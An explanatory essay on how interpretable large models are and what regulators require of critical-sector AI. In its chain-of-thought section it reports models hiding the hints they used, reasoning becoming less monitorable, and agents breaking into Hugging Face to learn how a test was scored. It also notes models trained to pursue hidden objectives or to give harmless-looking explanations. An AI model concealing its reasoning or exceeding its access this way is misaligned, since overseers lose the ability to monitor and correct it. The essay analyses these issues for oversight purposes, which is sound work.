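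Explainable models are still an option for narrower tasks. A hospital that asks a language model for a pneumonia patient's risk of dying could use the CURB-65 score or an additive model instead. But staff may never notice that a simpler tool exists, because a general model will answer almost any question.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) list summaries, documentation, question answering and decision support among the medical uses of language models. They warn that fluent answers can contain unsupported claims, change with the wording of the question, and reveal little about where the information came from or how certain it is. They also describe agents, systems built on these models that can retrieve evidence, choose tests and carry out several steps in a row.

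Other critical sectors also use large language models. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, has adopted a generative AI tool for searching its technical documents. In 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of language models. Even when a model only searches or summarises, its errors can be fatal, for example if a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy.

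### Training a network with most of its weights at zero

In an ordinary neural network, each unit connects to thousands of others and seems to do several unrelated jobs. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to discourage superposition by removing most of the network's weights, the parameters that set the strength of each connection. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

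The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same general ability. When the team disabled a circuit and left everything else running, performance collapsed, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

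One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the network, a component that can copy information from earlier in the text uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

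A circuit for closing Python lists was more revealing, because it let researchers predict the model's mistakes. Lists can contain other lists, so the model has to predict whether one closing bracket or two should come next. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and that stray brackets in an earlier comment should inflate it. The model made the expected mistakes in both cases. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability.

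This is the best evidence that reading a language model can reveal a fault that people had no other reason to look for, as reading the pneumonia models did with asthma. But the team interpreted only three circuits, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. They also had to choose the task beforehand. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. A doctor looking through Caruana's graphs, by contrast, didn't need to suspect a problem with asthma in advance.

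Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. They consider training the most capable models this way infeasible, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

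Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around the inefficiency of sparse models. One is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and hope that larger ordinary models contain similar circuits. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In an early test, the team altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to transfer the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. A sparse partner might need to cover only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything.

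### How many weights have a meaning

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later tested single weights instead of chosen tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then had a separate language model propose short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

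To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies undoes 0.008 of this, the rule's recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else undoes 0.001, the inverse is 0.1. The score is

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

which is 0.8 here. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules like "always", which would recover everything and explain nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then repeated the test on ten passages that had played no part in choosing the rule.

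| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary model, trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had a short description that worked. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had none. These descriptions also show only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

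The procedure avoids Durán and Jongsma's objection to explaining one opaque program with another, because the second program only suggests rules. Anyone can check those rules by removing the weight and measuring what happens.

### Routing a model through named concepts

Another design leaves the network dense but forces its output through a layer of concepts, much as concept bottleneck models do for images. The largest example is Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), a language model with eight billion parameters, which the company trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model's internal state splits into about 33,000 concepts with labels that people supplied, about 100,000 that it developed during training, and a remainder. The score for each possible next token is a simple sum:

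score = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

A user can therefore see exactly how much each concept added to the score, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining.

Guide Labs reports that concepts supply over 84% of the contribution to each token, and that removing the remainder makes little difference on several standard tests. Its model also did better on average than two models of similar size, LLaMA 2 and a DeepSeek model, although it had used less computing. So a concept layer need not make a language model perform badly. But these are the company's own figures, and the two models used for comparison date from 2023. A hospital would want a comparison with the models it could buy today.

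The 84% figure also combines the two kinds of concept, so it doesn't show how much of the output goes through labels that people chose. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples of the other kind, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These are easy to recognise, but somebody has to find and name each concept, and a few good examples don't show what the tens of thousands of others mean.

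A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model's concepts to match labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. The objection seems too strong for the model's last step, because the concepts' contributions do add up to the score, but it is fair for everything before that step. An ordinary network still determines which concepts are active, and a concept labelled "kidney disease" could carry other information, as the bone-spur scores did for x-rays.

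The concepts are also mostly topics and tones. Suppose a model recommends a dose of a blood thinner, and the explanation lists "anticoagulants" and "clinical tone" as the main contributors. Even if both are correct, the doctor wouldn't know whether the patient's poor kidney function affected the recommended dose.

### Reading a finished model

Most hospitals will use a model that nobody trained to be readable. The main tool for looking inside such a model has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network. At each point in a text, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder rewrites it as

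x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that the autoencoder has learned, and each a is the strength of that direction at this point in the text. There may be millions of directions, but nearly all the strengths are zero. One common training method minimises

(distance between x and the sum)² + λ × (total of the strengths, ignoring sign)

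so a larger λ gives a shorter sum and a rougher copy. Researchers then name a direction by reading the passages where its strength is high. In 2024, Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when its researchers turned the strength up, Claude brought the bridge into almost every answer.

The copy is never exact, so the autoencoder can miss something that affects the output. In March 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published discouraging results about the method's practical usefulness. The team compared autoencoders with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests from a model's internal state. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the internal numbers, fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. Detectors based on a few autoencoder directions did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and the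 team lowered the priority of its autoencoder research.

That result counts against using autoencoders to detect a known danger. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it can't reveal a problem nobody has thought of. The readable pneumonia model was valuable because it revealed such problems, and the DeepMind comparison didn't test whether autoencoders can do the same.

### Tracing one answer

In 2025, Anthropic went from listing active concepts to tracing how they affect each other. Its method replaces parts of the model with an approximation made of readable features, then draws an "attribution graph" showing how those features influenced each other and led to a particular answer. For example, when Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas, which then led to the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features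 with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. That experiment matters more than the graph because it confirmed that the intermediate step affected the answer.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, also highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) makes the method available for models whose parameters are public, and describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps.

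Anthropic's researchers felt that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Gao and colleagues add that the graphs don't fully explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, and that a clean graph shows how the model handles one prompt, not how it works in general.

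An investigator with 20 disputed answers might therefore get a useful graph for about five, if those answers were no harder to trace than the researchers' prompts. Medical records are much longer than most of those prompts, so five is probably optimistic. The method also takes hours, so nobody could use it at the bedside to check an alarm.

### The model's own account

A language model can also write its own explanation. Many recent models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text written before the answer. Anyone can read it, it takes almost no extra effort to obtain, and it is available for every answer the model reasons about. But the black box also produces this text, so it may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

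In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. It gave models pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except that one contained a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had almost certainly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so readers could not treat a thorough-looking explanation as a sign of honesty.

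Hospital notes often contain hints about the diagnosis. If a referral letter says "probably heart failure", a model might copy that diagnosis and then cite the patient's swollen ankles and breathlessness as the reasons for it. A doctor would take this for an independent second opinion, although the model had only repeated the one in the letter.

Circuit tracing showed that when Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. That method also gives the right answer, but it was not the one the network had used.

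The hint test may make the problem look worse than it is for long tasks. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may need written notes to complete a task with fifty steps, and those notes then have to contain real information. This is why developers use chains of thought for monitoring, with a person or another program checking them for signs of trouble.

An incident in July 2026 shows how useful this can be. During a security test, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, used the agents' reasoning to help reconstruct what had happened. It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. A record of their commands would have shown what they did, but given much less evidence of why. METR's conclusion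 depends on the reasoning being faithful, which is hard to confirm after the event.

Developers can't count on a model's chain of thought remaining informative. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that current chains of thought seemed informative about behaviour such as deception, but called full reliance on them "a brittle strategy" that might break down over time. In September 2026, it reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less monitorable. If developers penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions something undesirable, the model may also learn to stop mentioning it without changing its behaviour. A hospital that approved one model because its reasoning was reliable would have to check again with each new version.

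### When a language model explains another model

Some developers use language models to put other models' explanations into plain words. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for diabetes. A random forest makes the prediction, LIME lists the important facts, and a language model that can look up medical texts writes an explanation. Mannocci and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can invent things, but hope that looking up sources will reduce the risk.

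As a further precaution, the language model makes its own prediction, and the system shows the explanation only if that prediction matches the forest's. This is a weak safeguard. The forest was right for 75% of the test patients, the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. Both were therefore wrong for about 18% of patients, so about 22% of the predictions shown with an explanation were wrong, compared with 25% of the forest's predictions overall. The explanation also supports the language model's prediction, not the forest's. The two models can agree for different reasons, so a doctor reading the explanation may not learn why the forest made its prediction.

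### Letting the language model read and a simpler model decide

Leonelli proposes that a Bayesian network make the decision instead of the language model. Experts first write the network, a diagram with arrows showing which of the relevant facts depend on which, and a table of probabilities for each fact. For a welfare benefit, the facts might include income, residency and employment. The language model reads the application and fills in these facts, and the network calculates the result. If the network finds that some of the facts are inconsistent, it has the language model read the application again. Finally, a language model puts the result into words.

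The applicant could then challenge a particular fact or a particular arrow in the diagram. A hospital could do something similar with CURB-65 by having a language model find the five entries in a patient's notes and then calculating the score from them. If the model got each entry right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, about one patient in ten would have at least one wrong entry (1 − 0.98⁵). That is too many to ignore, but a nurse can compare five entries with the notes in a minute, whereas she couldn't check a bare estimate of 42%.

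Leonelli's framework is still a conceptual design, and he calls the translation from ordinary language into fixed categories its most uncertain part. For example, "works some weekends for her brother" might mean employed, unemployed or neither. The framework also can't help with tasks that have no short list of relevant facts, such as writing the discharge summary. Where it does fit, it reopens much of the choice that Leonelli considers closed, because the opaque part of the system does only work that people can check.

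### What a convincing result would look like

A doctor who relies on a model's explanation needs it to describe accurately how the model reached that particular answer, and she needs it before she has to act. Chains of thought arrive in time but are often inaccurate. Sparse circuits come closest to giving accurate explanations, but only for small models performing the task of closing brackets. No current method produces explanations good enough to justify trusting a large language model with a critical decision. A hospital that uses one for such a decision has to rely on testing or have staff check the output against the original records.

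A direct test of an explanation method would start with 1,000 answers chosen at random from real use. Engineers would use the method to predict which facts in the record each answer depended on. They would then change one of those facts, or one that supposedly didn't matter, run the model several times, and check whether the prediction held. A missing explanation would count as a failure, so a method that works on only a quarter of prompts would not pass.

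The test would also need a baseline that predicts which facts mattered using only the record and the answer. Many dependencies are obvious to anyone who knows medicine, so a method that looks inside the model might score 90% and still add nothing. The Google DeepMind team learned how useful autoencoders were only because it compared them with a simpler method.

Finding hidden faults needs a different test, and Anthropic ran an early version in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. This is encouraging, but the training data greatly helped the successful teams, so the result doesn't show how much examining the internals helped. A hospital or an army buying a model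 usually can't see the training data. A more useful experiment for them would be the comparison suggested earlier, between a team that can examine a model's internals and a team that can only run it, on a model as large as the ones they buy.

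## What regulators of medicine, aviation, defence and infrastructure require

An explainability requirement could mean any of the four demands described earlier, which range from reporting how well interpretable models perform to banning black boxes from critical decisions entirely.

Most of the main binding rules for critical sectors require some kind of explanation, but this often means an account of how the developer built and tested the system rather than the reasons for a particular output. The rules do not ban black boxes or require developers to look for an interpretable alternative.

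### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

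"Interpret" could mean two things here. Suppose the Seoul network estimates that a pneumonia patient has a 42% risk of dying within 30 days. A doctor might interpret this by knowing that about 42 of every 100 patients with the same estimate died in that time, which requires only good test data. Or she might need to know why the network gave this patient 42%, which requires an explanation.

Article 13 doesn't specify which, but most of its details concern testing. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it achieved in tests and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and the data used to train and test it. This information is close to the "institutional explanation" that Theunissen and Browning want doctors to have.

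The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A developer could argue that a system without this ability has nothing to describe, although a regulator could reply that the general duty of transparency still applies. The instructions also need to cover only "known or foreseeable" risks, so a developer who hadn't noticed that a pneumonia model rated asthmatics as low-risk might have nothing to disclose.

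The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the companion duty of human oversight. Developers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on it. Awareness is a weak protection, since in the experiments on oversight even clinicians who could see a heat map of the fault often followed bad advice. A developer might try to meet the awareness requirement by putting a warning on the screen.

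Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. An inspector can check whether this happened more easily than whether someone "correctly" interpreted an output. The rule has a large gap, however, because EU or national law can waive it for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

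The Act also calls for a "stop" button or similar means of halting the system in a safe state. This suits software that advises a doctor, who can carry on without it, but is harder to apply to a network that controls an aircraft, because the aircraft can't simply halt in the air. The oversight measures depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so the developer of such a network could presumably rely on a backup program.

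### When the duties begin

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, are not yet binding. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and the control of power grids. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including most medical devices.

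Besides a delay, medical-device companies wanted lawmakers to apply the AI requirements only through the existing device rules, and the European Parliament proposed a change along these lines. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the final compromise of May 2026 rejected this change. Only a narrow group of devices, such as some low-risk ones that manufacturers certify themselves, may fall outside the high-risk category.

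A separate proposal from December 2025 to revise the medical-device rules would apply the AI Act to these devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If lawmakers adopt it, Articles 13 and 14 might never apply directly to the Seoul network.

### The American test for medical software

US law asks a different question, which is whether medical software counts as a device at all. Software that does not count needs no review by the FDA. In 2016 Congress excluded software that helps health professionals make decisions, provided it meets four conditions:

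- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the current January 2026 guidance on these conditions as final. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

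Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that to meet the last condition, the supplier should describe in plain language the general method (machine learning, for example), the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. This applies "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", so a well-documented black box could pass, even though the condition seems to require a readable model.

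Blackman and Veerapen would approve of judging a black box by such an account, but Chan's objection still applies, because a doctor can't learn from it why the software recommended a particular antibiotic for a particular patient.

The FDA gives more weight to how quickly a user must act than to how readable the software is. Faruq and Deoras say that people rely on software more when they have to act quickly, because they have no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore tends to fail the last condition. The table gives some of the FDA's examples.

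| Software | FDA's treatment |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device |
| Predicts death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, for planning | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time readings, to guide immediate care | Device |
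| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device |

Nothing in the table depends on the type of model. A sepsis alarm that used five readable rules would be a device, while a neural network that predicted long-term heart trouble might not be one if its supplier documented it well. The type of data also matters. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as ordinary medical information, but it treats the readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device. The Seoul network analyses x-rays, so it would also be a device, however explainable it was.

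This approach is sensible because a doctor with an hour to spare can check a recommendation against the patient's notes, though she may not do so. The FDA also doesn't review software outside the device rules before sale, so nobody there confirms that the supplier's description is accurate.

Under the guidance, software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options normally fails the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This saves doctors from reading pointless alternatives, but it also removes the comparison between alternatives that seemed to help clinicians in two small studies. The supplier also has to decide in advance when only one option is appropriate.

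### Opaque devices that pass on results

Software that counts as a medical device is still lawful. Manufacturers must show that riskier devices are reasonably safe and effective, but many other devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither route requires a doctor to be able to follow the model's calculation.

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients in ordinary clinics. The system detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The clinic receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year.

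This is close to what London asks for, though the trial compared the system's results with expert readings of images and did not measure how many patients kept their sight. Under US law, explanation and testing partly substitute for each other. A supplier can avoid FDA review if a clinician can check the software's advice. If the software works too fast or on data too complex for a clinician to check, the supplier has to show the FDA evidence about the device itself. That evidence may be limited if the device only had to match an older product.

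### Aviation

The AI Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to them directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules, which must take those articles into account.

Engineers who certify ordinary flight software trace each part of the program to a written requirement and look for code that no requirement explains. They cannot do this for a neural network, because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement such as "turn right when an aircraft approaches from the left". EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second version appeared in 2024, therefore asks for other evidence, called learning assurance, which covers the choice of data, the training, and tests of how well the model works on new cases.

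The concept paper also separates explanations for engineers from explanations for pilots. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to know how the model behaves and why, and they have weeks to find out. They also need a recording of what the system received and did during the flight. A pilot needs an explanation she can absorb in the time available. If software advises her to climb, "traffic ahead, 300 feet below" may be enough. A list of SHAP values would be useless to her, although an engineer might learn something from a few thousand such lists.

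Most debates about explainability would improve if they distinguished between explanations for users and explanations for engineers, since one that doesn't help the user may still help an engineer. EASA varies its demands with the system's role, with levels ranging from software that assists a person, through software that works with a person as a team, to software that acts with little or no supervision.

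In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into detailed specifications and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not the most autonomous ones, where an explanation to a pilot would be least useful because no pilot would have time to act on it.

### Defence

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army or a private company operates them. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A program that picks out people in drone footage would be exempt when only an army used it, but probably not if a police force bought it to watch a demonstration.

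The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in 2020, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that others should be able to audit its methods and data sources.

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, goes further. Its 2023 version requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

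"Relevant personnel" need not include the soldier who fires. The department could meet the requirement with a few engineers who can explain a target-recognition model, while the operator sees only a box around a vehicle and a confidence score. EASA's distinction would help here, because engineers and operators need different information. An operator with ten seconds to decide needs to know, for example, whether the model has been reliable against vehicles under camouflage nets.

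In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in defence, including "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review procedures. The principles are political commitments by the member states, so someone harmed by a targeting error couldn't sue under them. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a classified system complies.

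### Power grids, nuclear plants and control systems

For infrastructure, the requirements depend largely on whether a system counts as a "safety component". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that refer to guidelines still in draft. Software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is high-risk because a failure could cause a crash, but a tool that only analyses traffic flow is not, because it doesn't change the lights.

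Predictive maintenance also falls outside the high-risk category in the Commission's examples on roads and gas pipelines, because other safety measures still work without it. By the same reasoning, Articles 13 and 14 would probably not apply to a European version of Rudin's project to predict failures under New York's streets.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether software is high-risk. Software that detects anomalies in a power grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as stability or shutdown, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check as part of a wider decision. A supplier could often describe the same product either way.

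The European Commission also treats a tool that warns the control centre of coming outages as low-risk, reasoning that a false warning would not cause an outage. This reasoning does not address outages that the tool fails to predict. If operators came to depend on the warnings, they might stop looking for signs of trouble themselves. The Commission would answer that the tool is only one precaution among several, which is true when a utility installs it but may become less true as staff get used to it.

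Nuclear regulators have so far offered principles instead of new rules. In 2024 the regulators of the UK, the US and Canada published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. Under its principles, a system needs more scrutiny the more harm its failure could do and the more it acts without people. The document search at Diablo Canyon would rank fairly low on both, and a network that could shut down a reactor would rank high. The paper treats the difficulty of explaining AI as one of several problems to manage, and does not require readable models.

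In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several allied countries issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. The agencies warn that opaque models make errors harder to diagnose, and they want people to remain responsible and systems to fail safely. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. Of all the documents discussed here, this guidance comes closest to excluding a type of black-box model from critical decisions, but it is not binding, and the exclusion applies only to language models.

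### Where explanation fits in an assurance case

Several of these sectors use assurance cases, also called safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British nuclear operators and suppliers of many British military systems need one. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is small enough for evidence to support.

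Suppose a utility wants a neural network to detect dangerous faults on a power line and cut the current, with a slower conventional relay behind it. The main claim is that the two together will miss no more than one fault in 100,000. The utility could support it as follows:

1. The network misses at most one fault in 1,000. The evidence is a test on 3,000 recorded faults with no misses.
2. The conventional relay misses at most one in 100. The evidence is its service record and an analysis of its design.
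3. The two fail independently, so the chance that both miss the same fault is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000.

Testing the network alone to that standard would take about 300,000 faults without a miss. The argument requires far fewer, but a reviewer can challenge each part of it. For example, if the network and the relay share a sensor, a broken sensor will disable both. If that sensor is broken during one fault in 10,000, the whole system will miss faults at least ten times as often as the main claim allows. A reviewer can find this problem from a wiring diagram, without an explanation of the network.

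Explanation becomes relevant when the reviewer doubts the first claim. The 3,000 recordings may all come from one model of recorder, and the network may have learned that recorder's quirks, as the x-ray networks learned to recognise hospitals. The utility could respond by examining what the network responds to, or by testing it on recordings from other equipment. An interpretable model would be easier to examine, and might remove the doubt altogether if it had only a few rules. A post-hoc explanation could also count as evidence, but the utility would need further evidence that it was faithful.

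If the case relies on a person to catch errors, it needs evidence that people catch them. The utility would have to measure how many planted errors its operators reject under realistic conditions, because neither an on-screen explanation nor a statement that operators were trained shows that they catch errors.

An assurance case therefore lets a regulator ask for an explanation only where the argument depends on one. This fits the view that reliability should come first, but it also allows for Rudin's concern, because a reviewer can reject a claim that nobody understands well enough to defend.

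Assurance cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Someone who has already decided to buy a neural network could just as easily start by assuming that it is safe.

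### How the regimes compare

| Regime | What it asks for | Status | Closest of the four demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users can interpret outputs, override them and stop the system | Law, applying from December 2027 and August 2028 | Supply some explanation |
| US test for medical software | Clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation | Law in force, with non-binding guidance from January 2026 | Supply some explanation, or face the device rules |
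| US review of medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to an older device | Law in force | None |
| EASA | Separate explanations for engineers and for users | Guidance from 2024, and a proposal from November 2025 | Supply some explanation |
| US defence policy | Relevant personnel can audit and explain the technology | Internal policy from 2020 and 2023 | Supply some explanation |
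| NATO | "Appropriately understandable" applications | Political commitment from 2021 | Supply some explanation |
| UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators | Scrutiny that matches the harm and the autonomy | Joint principles from 2024 | None |
| Guidance on operational technology | Human responsibility, safe failure, no language models in safety decisions | Advice from December 2025 | Keep some black boxes out |

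No regime in the table requires developers to report how well an interpretable model does on the same task, as Rudin's milder proposal would. This is surprising, because such a requirement would not restrict anyone's choice of model and would cost little compared with a clinical trial. It would also give regulators the evidence they need to decide whether a stricter rule is worthwhile.

### Vague duties and token explanations

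Most of these rules depend on words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently". Critics worry that a supplier can satisfy them with an explanation that looks helpful but reveals almost nothing, such as a heat map that would look much the same for any output. Günther and colleagues cite research in which developers trained models whose explanations always look harmless, and other research which found that auditors find it very hard to check explanations afterwards. An inspector who receives only the explanations may therefore be unable to tell whether a supplier is honest.

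The reply is that a law naming particular methods would soon be out of date. If lawmakers had required heat maps made by guided backpropagation in 2017, they would have mandated a method that failed the network-scrambling test a year later. The European Commission's FAQ *Scope and objectives* says that the AI Act sets the required results and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice, which are easier to revise.

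But the standards are late. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them, and they missed their deadline of August 2025. The delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A system that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the people who write them will largely decide what "sufficiently transparent" means. The critics will have been right if the standards require only an explanation feature and a page about it in the manual.

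The standards could avoid both problems by specifying a test instead of a method. For a sepsis alarm, a standard might adopt the test suggested earlier, in which nurses must quickly pick out a mistyped reading. The developer could use a readable model, a post-hoc explanation or a simple list of readings, and could switch to a better method later. Somebody would have to choose a task, a pass mark and a time limit for each kind of system, and developers would learn to design for the test. But an inspector could repeat the test with other nurses and other cases, and a token explanation would probably fail it.
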